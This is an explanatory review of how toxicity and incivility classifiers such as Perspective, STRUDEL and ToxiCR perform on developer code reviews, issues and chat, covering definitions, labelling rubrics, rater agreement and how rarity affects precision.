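# Toxicity and Incivility Classifiers in Software-Developer Communication: Accuracy, Bias and the Risk of Driving Contributors Away

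## How toxicity and incivility are defined and measured in developer communication

Software developers discuss and decide much of their work in writing. In open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and change, most of that writing is public. Users report faults, volunteers propose changes, and both argue about them. A small part of this writing is hostile, and researchers and platforms have built classifiers to find it. A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a class, here toxic or non-toxic, civil or uncivil.

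*Did You Miss My Comment or What?* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) recounts how four senior members of the community around the programming language Perl stepped down over its internal troubles. One of them had become leader in 2016 hoping to rid the mailing list of abuse, and left in 2021 citing "continuous bullying and hostility". If a classifier misses such abuse, people remain exposed to it, and if it flags a civil comment, the writer comes under suspicion and the project may lose a contributor. How often these errors happen depends first on what the classifier's builders decided to call toxic.

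### Where developers talk, and what maintainers can do

GitHub, the most popular host for open-source projects, gives each project two main kinds of discussion thread. An issue reports a bug or requests a feature. A pull request proposes a change to the code, which other developers examine and comment on in a process called code review. Maintainers, who have authority to accept changes, decide whether to include it. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, do the same work by email. *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (Ferreira, Cheng and Adams, 2021) describes how a developer sends a patch (a proposed change) to a mailing list that carries more than 1,000 messages a day, and maintainers accept it, reject it or reply with objections. Some projects also have a chat room, on services such as Gitter, where the tone is more informal. Companies keep their threads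 private. At Google every change must pass review, and *Predicting Developers’ Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) notes that almost all reviewed code is eventually accepted, so author and reviewer have to resolve any disagreements.

For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) collected 124,757 GitHub conversations from 340 active projects, with about 100,000 participants. Of the participants who held a single role throughout, 86% had no affiliation with the projects they wrote to. However, people who had contributed code or held a position in the project wrote 56% of the comments. The conversations are short, with a median of three comments and 41 words, so human readers and classifiers have little context.

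When a thread turns hostile, maintainers can close the issue, lock it so that only they can comment, or delete it. They can also edit, delete or hide single comments, block an account, or point to the project's code of conduct, which sets out expected behaviour. In the 100 toxic issues that Miller and colleagues examined, maintainers closed 45, locked 26 and blocked a user in only one, and 21 threads contained an appeal to the code of conduct. The counts for locked threads and code-of-conduct appeals run high because the researchers had searched for both. Projects rarely adopt moderation bots, and people did all this by hand. More often, people replied. Someone took up the complaint in 58 of the issues, and the discussion turned constructive in 32 of those and more toxic in 19.

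### Four definitions and one blunt comment

Researchers have studied this hostility under several names. Miller and colleagues adopted the definition of toxicity used by Google's Jigsaw unit, which is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Incivility is broader. Ferreira and colleagues took the term from research on online news comments, where it means an unnecessarily disrespectful tone toward a discussion, its participants or its topic. In the kernel emails they found seven uncivil features: bitter frustration, impatience, irony, mocking, name calling, threat and vulgarity. An email could count as uncivil without containing an insult. For example, they coded a maintainer's complaint about "a patch which has been corrupted by your email client" as bitter frustration. They counted a bare command as negative in tone but not uncivil.

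Pushback applies only to code review and is defined by the experience of the person under review. Egelman and colleagues define it as perceived, unnecessary conflict between people while a reviewer is blocking a change. They divided it into five feelings they could ask about: conflict with the other person, approval withheld too long, demands for excessive changes, dread of future reviews, and frustration. Qiu, Vasilescu and colleagues, in *Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review*, classify persistent nitpicking as pushback but not toxicity, whereas a personal attack can be both. Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues (2022), in *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion*, take the term "destructive criticism" from applied psychology and use it for negative feedback that is both nonspecific and inconsiderate. Inconsiderate feedback is harsh, sarcastic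 or threatening, or blames poor work on the person's flaws.

The remark "This is seriously obtuse", which Gunawardena and colleagues took from a real review, is destructive criticism because it doesn't identify anything to fix and its tone is harsh. It is probably also uncivil, since disrespect toward the topic is enough. It is harder to say whether it is toxic. The remark contains no swear word and concerns the code. Rahman and colleagues, who ask whether a reasonable contributor could feel unwelcome, allow that harsh technical criticism can be non-toxic if it stays professional, so two careful raters could disagree. Nobody can tell from the words alone whether the remark is pushback, because that depends on whether the reviewer was holding up the change and how the exchange felt to the change's author.

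Small changes in wording can change which of these definitions a comment meets. *Don't Give Destructive Criticism in Code Review* (Blincoe, 2022), a talk by one of Gunawardena's co-authors, gives two versions of a reviewer's objection to an unnecessary null check (a test for a missing value). The harsh version opens with "What the heck is this?" and then says that the code doesn't need the check. The considerate version only tells the author that the check is unnecessary. The harsh version is rude but specific, so it meets only half of the definition of destructive criticism.

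Readers also differ in how they judge harsh comments, so a definition based on the reader's reaction can label the same comment differently depending on who reads it. Gunawardena and colleagues asked 93 software practitioners to rate harsh and considerate comments for validity and appropriateness on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, respondents rated the harsh comments as slightly valid (0.43) but inappropriate (−1.25). Women rated them less appropriate (−1.55) than men did (−0.95). Some respondents wrote that harsh feedback is sometimes necessary and easier to understand, while others wrote that inconsiderate feedback is never acceptable.

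### The forms toxicity takes in open source

Toxic issues are so rare that a random sample would contain few of them, so Miller and colleagues searched GitHub in four ways. They ran a toxicity detector over about 28 million issues and comments from the spring of 2020, searched the comments for the phrase "code of conduct", and looked for issues that maintainers had locked as "too heated" and for issues that had since disappeared. After reading a subset by hand, they selected 100 toxic issues, at most two from any one project. Such a sample can show which forms of toxicity exist, but not how common each is across GitHub.

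They sorted the first toxic comment in each issue into five forms, and put 38 of the issues under more than one.

| Form | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 55 | A user calls a project's maintainers "criminal crooks" after mistaking a documented feature for malware |
| Entitled | 25 | A user whose complaint has already led to changes opens a new issue to protest that the old one is closed |
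| Unprofessional | 23 | A writer apologises for a mistake by applying a slur to himself or herself |
| Arrogant | 21 | A user asks about a standard and gets the reply "A baseline for developers. Use Google." |
| Trolling | 17 | A user submits a pull request that deletes all the code |

Only about half of the comments, and fewer than half of the insults (24 of 55), contained an expletive, so a program that searches for bad words would miss many of them. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Study Finds Toxicity in the Open-Source Community Varies From Other Online Forums*, Miller describes toxicity in open source as "more contextual, entitled, subtle and passive-aggressive" than on other sites.

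The triggers were mostly mundane. In 34 issues someone could not get the software to work, in 31 people argued over politics or ideology (often Microsoft's involvement), and in 22 they had a technical disagreement. One user disparaged the maintainer's professional skill after losing a long argument over whether a tool should support Windows XP.

People who had opened issues before but had no public code wrote 39 of the toxic comments. Project members, including anyone who had ever contributed code to the project, wrote 19, mostly in reply to a demand or complaint and in milder words. Rahman and colleagues checked the pattern on their much larger collection, in which 0.76% of conversations were toxic. Outsiders wrote 44% of all comments but 58% of those in toxic conversations. However, of the 16 people who appeared in ten or more toxic conversations, 15 had administrative rights in at least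 one project. All 15 had both written toxic comments and moderated other people's, sometimes in the same comment. A project that relies on its maintainers to judge tone may therefore be relying partly on people who write toxic comments themselves.

### The labelling rule decides part of the result

To train or test a toxicity classifier, people must first label examples by hand according to a rubric. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) used a nine-rule rubric to label 6,533 code review comments from Android, Chromium OS and LibreOffice and 4,140 Gitter messages from the cryptocurrency project Ethereum. Any swear word makes a text toxic, whatever its target, and so does an abbreviation such as "wtf". Insults to a person or their work, attacks on identity, threats, sexual references and flirtation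 are also toxic. The eighth rule exempts writers who call themselves or their own work stupid or dumb, as in "Stupid me, my editor shows them the same color", provided that the text breaks none of the earlier rules. Under the ninth rule, everything else is non-toxic.

Under this rubric, a cheerful "damn, nice fix" could count as toxic if the rater considers "damn" a curse. "This is seriously obtuse" would probably also count, as an insult to someone's work. Entitlement, the second most common form in Miller's sample, has no separate rule. A demanding message without insults or swearing therefore falls under the ninth rule, and a classifier trained on these labels learns to treat such messages as non-toxic.

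The two groups also treat self-deprecation differently. Miller and colleagues count slurs that writers direct at themselves as unprofessional comments, and so include them in their toxic sample. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, note the conflict but keep their own rule, marking self-deprecation as toxic only when it involves profanity. They report that profanity is the most common form of toxicity in GitHub pull requests, ahead of trolling and insults. Profanity could not rank first in Miller's typology, which treats it as a measure of severity that can apply to any of the five forms. This difference in classification makes the rankings hard to compare, though it does not fully explain why they differ, because the two studies also drew on different threads.

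### How far human raters agree

Two of the authors labelled every text in the 2020 collection independently. They agreed on 91.1% of the code review comments and 90.1% of the chat messages. Raw percentages flatter, though, because two people who both answer "non-toxic" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

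A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. After discussion, the raters labeled 20% of the code review comments toxic. If each rater had labeled 20% of the comments toxic at random, they would have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. Chance agreement was lower for the chat messages, at about 54%, because 35.4% of them were toxic. Kappa was therefore higher for chat (0.781) than for code review (0.727), although raw agreement was slightly lower for chat. By the usual convention, both values count as substantial agreement, which ranges from 0.61 to 0.80.

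Agreement scores between raters still leave a good deal of doubt about which texts are toxic. In one set of code review comments, the raters disagreed on 583, and 1,310 were eventually labelled toxic. Other teams report similar agreement scores, with 0.82 for Miller and colleagues and 0.78 for Rahman and colleagues, who
used a batch chosen because a machine was likely to have mislabelled it. Ferreira and colleagues had to distinguish many features of tone, and their scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.96 depending on the feature.

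All of these numbers measure agreement between researchers who share a rulebook, not agreement with the people in the conversation. At a Linux conference, Ferreira and colleagues asked a group of 22 contributors, nearly all from the kernel community, to classify three real kernel emails. Half called the first email civil, 30% called it uncivil, and the rest were unsure. Its recipient, who was in the room, explained what the text did not show, that the sender was a colleague of 20 years and not a native speaker of English.

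### From words to a score, and from a score to a flag

A text classifier splits a comment into words or pieces of words, turns each into numbers, and uses weights to combine the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to the human labels. The simplest version adds up one weight per word and converts the total, z, into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose, using invented weights, that every text starts at −3 and "stupid" adds 4. A comment with "stupid" and no other weighted words has z = 1 and scores 0.73. If "me" subtracts 2, then "stupid me" has z = −1 and scores 0.27. Larger models such as BERT, a neural network for language, represent each word in light of the words around it, so they can, at least in principle, distinguish who is calling whom stupid.

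When a classifier outputs a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a text. Sarker and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for such tools in their 2020 comparison. A higher threshold produces fewer flags, which usually means fewer false alarms and more missed abuse.

### Precision, recall and the effect of rarity

Four measures describe how well a classifier flags toxic text. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that the classifier flags. Accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, is nearly useless when toxic comments are rare. If 1% of comments are toxic, a program that never flags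 anything is 99% accurate.

Precision depends on how common toxicity is, and the dependence is easy to derive. Take N texts, of which a share p is toxic (the prevalence). With recall r, the classifier correctly flags r·p·N of them. With false-positive rate f, it also flags f·(1 − p)·N texts that are harmless. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

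Now suppose that 1% of comments are toxic and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 comments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-toxic | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Precision is 90 / 585, or about 15%, so more than five in six flags are against someone who did nothing wrong. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

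The invented figure is close to a real one. Miller and colleagues read 494 issues that their detector had flagged and found 82 of them toxic, which is a precision of 17% in the terms used here. They report a "false positive rate" of 0.83, but they calculated it over the flagged issues, not the harmless ones.

Test results often look much better, usually because toxicity is far more common in the test set than in ordinary discussion. Researchers select texts this way to get enough toxic examples, as Sarker and colleagues did with their 20%. If p is 20% in the formula and recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision rises from 15% to 82% and the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.86. However, Sarker and colleagues chose about half of their texts because an existing tool had scored them as likely toxic, so their harmless examples include many that look toxic. A classifier may well have a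 lower false-positive rate on everyday comments than on those, which would raise its precision.

The false-positive rate is the most relevant measure for the person writing the comments. At a rate of 5%, a developer who posts 20 civil comments will get one wrong flag on average, however rare abuse is in the project.

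## Perspective and other general-purpose classifiers on code review comments

The first classifiers that researchers tried on developers' comments were general-purpose ones, trained on text from outside software development, such as news or Wikipedia comments. The best known is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers and platforms moderate discussions. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that Perspective handles almost two billion requests a day from more than 1,000 partners.

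### How Perspective scores a comment

*Google*, a page of notes from Perspective's documentation for users of the moderation tool ModsysML, describes how Perspective is trained. Three to ten crowd workers mark whether each comment is toxic, and the share who say yes becomes its label. If six out of ten say yes, the label is 0.6. The model learns to predict these labels from millions of comments, including many from Wikipedia and The New York Times. According to the notes, a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten people would consider the comment toxic.

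Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half of the comments were toxic, so a score doesn't give the probability that a comment is toxic where toxicity is rare. Perspective also scores each text without the rest of the thread, so "Let's kill them" gets the same score in a code review as under a news story about prisoners. Because the service scores only the first 501 characters, it would miss an insult at the end of a long error log.

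Jigsaw did not intend Perspective to moderate on its own. In an early page, Conversation AI, the Google research effort behind the service, advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". The ModsysML notes suggest that a site with few moderators hold back only comments scoring 0.9 or higher, and that social scientists try thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9.

### The 2020 benchmark

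Sarker and colleagues tested Perspective and four other classifiers on their 6,533 code review comments and 4,140 Gitter messages. As a baseline, they used 3,000 comments from Jigsaw's labelled Wikipedia data, 1,000 of them toxic. DPCNN and BFS are neural networks trained on Jigsaw's public data, and BFS builds on BERT. HSD was trained on about 25,000 tweets to detect hate speech and offensive language. STRUDEL is the only one of the five designed for developer communication, and it uses Perspective's score as an input.

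| Classifier | Baseline F1 | Review precision | Review recall | Review F1 | Chat precision | Chat recall | Chat F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.858 | 0.397 | 0.762 | 0.522 | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.753 |
| STRUDEL | 0.843 | 0.347 | 0.861 | 0.495 | 0.626 | 0.880 | 0.732 |
| DPCNN | 0.861 | 0.708 | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.901 | 0.511 | 0.652 |
| BFS | 0.859 | 0.663 | 0.253 | 0.366 | 0.892 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
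| HSD | 0.577 | 0.705 | 0.051 | 0.095 | 0.978 | 0.238 | 0.382 |

Perspective had the best F1 score on code review, but its precision was 0.397, compared with 0.762 on the baseline. These rates imply that it caught about 1,000 of the 1,310 toxic review comments and wrongly flagged about 1,515 others, or 29% of the non-toxic comments in the sample. Its accuracy was 72%, lower than the 80% a program would have scored by never flagging anything.

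DPCNN, BFS and HSD made the opposite error. DPCNN wrongly flagged only about 150 comments but missed more than 70% of the toxic ones. HSD caught about 67 of the 1,310 toxic comments.

All five tools did better on chat than on code review. Sarker and colleagues attributed this to chat having a larger share of toxic messages and more swearing, which most of the tools recognised reliably. They concluded that a project could use an off-the-shelf classifier if it only needed to catch profanity, but that none of the five was good enough to detect toxicity in general.

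The classifiers also disagreed with one another. On code review, Cohen's kappa was 0.225 between Perspective and DPCNN and 0.023 between STRUDEL and HSD, which is barely better than chance. Only Perspective and STRUDEL agreed substantially (0.777), as expected because one uses the other's output. A researcher counting toxic review comments could therefore get quite different results by switching classifiers. No classifier had a kappa above 0.351 with the human labels.

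### How the sampling shapes the results

Sarker and colleagues used Perspective to choose which comments to label, because fewer than 1% of a random sample would have been toxic. They ran it over about 1.34 million review comments from the three projects and kept all 3,213 that scored above 0.5. They then divided the lower scores into five equal bands and drew 664 comments at random from each.

Precision fell partly because only a fifth of the review comments were toxic, compared with a third of the baseline comments. If Perspective had kept its baseline recall and its baseline false-positive rate of about 15%, its precision on the review sample would still have dropped to about 0.62. The remaining fall, from 0.62 to 0.40, reflects comments that were harder to classify, many of them in the sample only because Perspective had scored them high.

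The false-positive rate of 29% is therefore a poor guide to everyday code review. Perspective scored only 3,213 of all the review comments, or 0.24%, above 0.5. Even if those included all 1,310 toxic comments in the sample, the other 1,903 flags would be wrong. That is at least 59% of the flags, but only about one wrong flag for every 700 comments. A developer who wrote 20 civil review comments would probably never get one, while someone who wrote a thousand could expect one or two, or more if they often used terms like "daemon" and "dead code".

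The same numbers support Hartmann and colleagues' objection to reading the scores as probabilities. If a score above 0.5 meant that a comment was more likely toxic than not, most of the 3,213 comments should have been toxic, but at most 41% were.

Recall is much less certain, and the published figure of 0.762 is probably far higher than Perspective would achieve in ordinary use. The researchers labelled nearly every comment that Perspective had scored as toxic, but only 3,320 of the more than 1.3 million that it had scored lower. Across the review and chat collections, 9.3% of the labelled low-scoring texts were toxic. That share can't be applied to all low-scoring texts, because the researchers drew equally from each score band and the bands were probably very unequal in size. But if just one in 1,000 of the low-scoring review comments were toxic, Perspective would have missed more than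 1,300 toxic comments, and its recall would be below half.

Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed whole categories of toxicity that Perspective scores low. Anyone who uses Perspective to select texts for human labelling runs the same risk. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of work on developer communication, recommends using Perspective this way because it saves effort, but criticises the secrecy around its training data and updates.

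The published numbers also don't match. The researchers selected 3,213 review comments with scores above 0.5, but the precision and recall they report imply only about 2,515 flags at the same threshold. For chat, the counts are 1,950 and about 1,674. They don't explain the difference. Jigsaw may have changed the model between the two steps, since it retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later case in which other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts for language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Most of the flags on review comments were wrong under either count.

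The benchmark also used a lower threshold than the 0.7 or 0.9 in the ModsysML notes. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer comments and probably improved precision, but it would have missed more toxic comments. Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2021) used 0.7 in *Towards offensive language detection and reduction in four Software Engineering communities*. They kept comments that reached that score and matched a list of offensive word patterns, then checked them by hand. They found offensive language in 0.07% of GitHub comments, 0.14% on Stack Overflow, 0.19% on Slack and 0.43% on Gitter. Because every comment had to pass both filters, their results don't show how precise Perspective is on its own at 0.7.

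### Technical words that look hostile

Sarker and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by reading comments that most of the classifiers had misjudged. Many contained a word that is violent, sexual or insulting in ordinary English but has a neutral technical meaning.

| Word | Meaning in software | Harmless comment that tools misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| kill | stop a program or remove code | "they don't seem to be needed, so let's kill them" |
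| dead | no longer in use | "Remove the old, dead code." |
| dummy | placeholder | "An empty dummy file should work." |
| daemon | program that runs in the background | "lxc should be built even if USE=daemon is not sent" |
| naked | a pointer (stored memory address) without automatic management | "what to do with the naked C++ pointers" |
| dirty | changed since it was last saved | "why not place this in the dirty bits iteration?" |
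| garbage | meaningless leftover data | "so it doesn't have garbage in it" |
| dump | write data out | "Use json.dump, json.load instead of doing your own string parsing." |

They found the same problem with "execute", "die", "junk" and "trash". Some tools also misread capitalised identifiers, the names programmers give to things in their code. "Make this another DCHECK" is a request for a routine check, but a classifier trained on news comments probably had no examples of the word. Pasted code also caused errors, and the researchers suggest removing it before classification.

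Other errors came from developers being modest. Most of the classifiers flagged every text that contained "stupid", "dumb", "idiot", "fool" or "ignorant", including "Maybe a stupid question: where's this variable defined?" Flagging such modest comments is an error under Sarker and colleagues' rubric, but Jigsaw's crowd workers may have judged them differently.

Sarker and colleagues did not count how many false alarms each word caused or report separate lists for each classifier, so it is unclear how many of Perspective's roughly 1,515 false alarms would disappear if it handled these words correctly.

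### STRUDEL, the first classifier for developers

An obvious remedy is to replace the misleading words, as the first toxicity classifier for developers did. In *Stress and Burnout in Open Source*, Raman, Cao and colleagues (2020) built it to study the hostile demands that wear out maintainers. Sarker and colleagues call it STRUDEL, after the Carnegie Mellon University laboratory where it originated.

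Raman and colleagues looked for examples of toxicity in GitHub issues that maintainers had locked as "too heated" and in threads where a maintainer had used the word "attitude". They labelled 386 threads, 167 of which contained at least one toxic comment. They used half for testing and the other half for training, along with 225 randomly chosen non-toxic threads.

This was too little text to train a large model, so they combined the outputs of existing tools. They tried comment length, word frequencies, sentiment and a count of angry words, but the best version used only Perspective's toxicity score and a politeness score from a Stanford University detector. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes, classified each comment as toxic or non-toxic from these two scores.

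Raman and colleagues compared 10,000 GitHub issues with general English to find words that are significantly more common in software discussions, such as "abort" and "kill". STRUDEL replaces these words only in comments it has already flagged, so this step can remove flags but not add them. It substitutes a neutral filler for each word, recalculates the scores and classifies the comment again.

In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, STRUDEL reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.42. On the half of the labelled data kept for testing, these fell to 0.75 and 0.35. Raman and colleagues then ran it on 100,000 random GitHub issues, read 100 of those it flagged, and found that half were toxic. With only 100 issues, the true precision could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, but one would expect a drop like this when a classifier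 moves from a collection where toxic threads are common to a random sample. The researchers also suspected that it had learned peculiarities of its small training set.

They considered this good enough for studying trends, assuming that the errors were randomly distributed. Using STRUDEL, they found that toxicity on GitHub fell between 2012 and 2018 and was lower in corporate projects than in others. If about half of the flags are wrong, these findings depend heavily on that assumption. A corporate project could look less toxic because its users write fewer of the words that the classifier wrongly flags.

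STRUDEL did worse than plain Perspective in the 2020 benchmark. It caught more of the toxic review comments but wrongly flagged about 2,120 harmless ones, some 600 more than Perspective did. Its builders had measured high precision and low recall, and the benchmark found the reverse. This may be partly because they trained it on issues rather than code reviews. Raman and colleagues write that the tool recalculates all scores after replacing the words, whereas Sarker and colleagues write that it gives Perspective the original text and uses the altered text only for the politeness score. If the second description matches the code run in the benchmark, "kill" would still have raised the Perspective score.

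Even when it works as intended, replacing words can hide real insults, because developers also use those words against each other. Sarker and colleagues found "it is garbage here" in a complaint about someone's change, and "go kill yourself" elsewhere in their data. With "garbage" replaced by a neutral filler, the complaint contains nothing that a classifier could recognise as hostile. A fixed list of harmless words therefore can't remove false alarms without also causing some misses. For words such as "stupid" and "idiot", Sarker and colleagues argue that a reliable classifier must identify whom or what the word refers to, so that it can recognise self-deprecation. The same ability might also help a classifier distinguish garbage in memory from "garbage" as a criticism of a colleague's work. Sarker and colleagues also retrained DPCNN and BFS on developers' comments, which improved both considerably.

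### Perspective's replacement and shutdown

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that replaced the 2020 version of Perspective. Earlier models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which makes them error-prone on misspellings and unfamiliar words. The new model takes in the individual bytes of a text and learns how to group them. Its labelled training data contained 38 million comments in many languages, with English by far the most common.

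Lees and colleagues tested the new Perspective model on comments from Perspective's own traffic, news comments, tweets, disguised swear words, hateful uses of emoji and covert toxicity, but not on developers' comments. On English comments from Perspective's traffic, it scored only slightly higher than the old model. I am guessing that processing text as bytes might help it with names such as DCHECK.

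Researchers have continued to use Perspective on developer text without measuring its accuracy there. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2026) presents a system that checks comments before they are posted. The system labels a comment as severely offensive only if it is flagged by both a classifier trained on Stack Overflow comments and a second check that combines Perspective with word patterns. The paper reports how well the classifiers and the system perform, but gives no separate figure for Perspective. Others have moved to different tools. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025), a study of 91,929 comments on GitHub bug reports, used a classifier built for code review together with a large language model.

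Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will close it after 31 December. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites "less demand for a standalone tool" and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets so that researchers can keep studying them, but nobody will be able to score new texts after the closure. Anyone who wants to test whether the current model classifies the 2020 review comments better than the old one has until the end of the month to do so.

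## ToxiCR and ToxiShield: classifiers trained on code review comments

The 2020 benchmark showed that general-purpose models improve considerably when retrained on developers' comments. The same research group then built ToxiCR, a classifier trained only on labelled code review comments. *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR* (Sarker, Turzo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program cleans up a comment, converts it to numbers, scores it from 0 to 1, and flags it if the score is 0.5 or above.

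### The 19,651 labelled comments

The 6,533 review comments from the benchmark make up one third of the collection. The other 13,118 come from OpenStack, a family of projects that make software for running cloud data centres. The researchers ran Perspective over about 2.1 million OpenStack review comments, kept all 4,118 that scored above 0.5, and drew 1,800 at random from each of five lower score bands. Two of them labelled every new comment with the nine-rule rubric and agreed on 96.1% before discussing the rest. They report a kappa of 0.92, but 96.1% agreement with 19% of the comments toxic gives about 0.87. Both values count as almost perfect agreement.

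In the combined collection, 3,757 comments (19.1%) are toxic. At least 83% of these had scored above 0.5 on Perspective, because the researchers found only 638 toxic texts among the lower-scoring ones they read. ToxiCR therefore learned mostly from toxicity that Perspective had picked out, and its test data were selected the same way, so they can't show what Perspective overlooks. The researchers consider this selection bias negligible because the collection is large, but a larger sample chosen the same way would still leave out the toxicity that Perspective overlooks.

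The selection method also captured many harmless comments that look toxic, which could help a classifier learn the difference. At least 2,000 of the comments scored above 0.5 on Perspective but turned out to be harmless.

ToxiCR's rubric is stricter about swearing than the guidelines Jigsaw wrote for its crowd workers. Jigsaw's guidelines use an enthusiastic thank-you with a swear word in it as an example of a comment that is not toxic or is hard to judge. ToxiCR's rubric classes it as toxic, on the grounds that swearing has no place in a healthy professional exchange. ToxiCR will therefore flag a developer's comment that swears in delight, and the evaluation will count the flag as correct.

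### From a comment to a score

ToxiCR first cleans the text. Five steps are mandatory and three are optional.

| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Link removal | Deletes web addresses | |
| Contraction expansion | Writes out 153 short forms | "shouldn't" becomes "should not" |
| Symbol removal | Deletes characters such as # and & | "#1541928" becomes "1541928" |
| Repetition removal | Shortens stretched words | "looooooooser" becomes "loser" |
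| Unmasking | Restores disguised or abbreviated forms of 85 swear words | "sh*t" becomes the full word |
| Identifier splitting (optional) | Splits names in code into words | "isCrap" becomes "is Crap" |
| Keyword removal (optional) | Deletes 90 words that belong to programming languages | "These static values" becomes "These values" |
| Profanity count (optional) | Adds the number of swear words as a separate input | |

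Identifier splitting and keyword removal are the only steps specific to software. Identifier splitting is meant to expose swearing inside the names of variables and functions. Keyword removal deletes words such as "while" and "catch", which carry no information about tone. Neither step deals with "kill" or "dead". Unlike STRUDEL, ToxiCR has no list of harmless technical words, so it has to learn from the labelled examples when such words are harmless.

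The next step turns the cleaned text into numbers, and the method depends on the algorithm. The five simplest algorithms use a weight for each word that rises with its frequency in the comment and falls with its frequency in the whole collection:

weight = (occurrences in the comment / words in the comment) × ln(all comments / comments containing the word)

If "crap" appears once in a ten-word comment and in 100 of the 19,651 comments overall, its weight is 0.1 × ln(196.5), or about 0.53. If "the" also appears once in that comment but occurs in 12,000 comments overall, its weight is only 0.05. Word order doesn't affect these weights, so they are the same for "you are stupid, not me" and "me stupid, you are not". The four neural networks other than BERT start from a ready-made list of numbers for each word, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings. BERT computes a word's numbers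 from the sentence around it.

BERT arrives already trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. The researchers then adjusted its weights on the labelled comments to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −[y × ln(s) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)]

Here s is the score, and y is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one. A toxic comment with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes.

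### How the algorithms compared

The researchers tested ten algorithms with every combination of the optional cleaning steps, using tenfold cross-validation repeated five times. The table shows some of their results, along with those of existing tools on the same comments. The retrained STRUDEL is the researchers' own simplified version.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
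|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 21% |
| STRUDEL, original | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 24% |
| STRUDEL, retrained | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.898 | 0.698 | 0.785 | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 0.917 | 0.845 | 0.879 | 1.9% |
| BERT | 0.907 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 2.2% |

BERT with keyword removal performed best, with an accuracy of 95.8% and an F1 score of 0.889. A program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of about 81%.

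Most of the gain over Perspective came from the training data. Retraining STRUDEL on the same comments raised its F1 score from 0.55 to 0.85, and ToxiCR added another 0.04. The mandatory cleaning also seems to have helped, since the neural network DPCNN scored 0.78 without it and about 0.85 with it. Keyword removal raised BERT's F1 score by 0.002, which was not statistically significant, but the software-specific steps did more for some of the simpler algorithms.

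The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, came within 0.01 of BERT and trained in about one minute instead of 27. It uses only word weights and the profanity count, so it cannot tell who is insulting whom. Its result suggests that word choice alone determines most of the labels in this collection, as expected when the rubric's first rule counts every swear word as toxic. The collection contains little subtle hostility, which is harder to classify.

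ToxiCR also did fairly well outside code review. Without retraining, its BERT version reached a precision of 0.897, a recall of 0.802 and an F1 score of 0.847 on the benchmark's 4,140 Gitter messages. Perspective's F1 score was 0.753 in 2020.

### Where ToxiCR goes wrong

ToxiCR's best version wrongly flagged 373 harmless comments and missed 483 toxic ones in one full round of testing. Perspective would have wrongly flagged roughly 3,300, based on its false-positive rate on the same collection. Two researchers read all 856 of ToxiCR's errors and sorted them by cause.

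| Cause | Share of wrong flags | Share of misses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General misreading | 45% | 46% | Flagged: "I think they came from a messed up rebase." |
| Technical words | 40% | 43% | Flagged: "you probably wanted 'die' here" |
| Self-deprecation | 13% | 11% | Flagged: "Missing entry in kerneldoc above... (stupid me)" |
| Abbreviations | 2% | none | Flagged: mentions of WTF, a part of the browser engine WebKit |
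| Unclear even to the raters | 0.3% | 1% | Missed: a complaint about "poop" in the code, followed by an apology |

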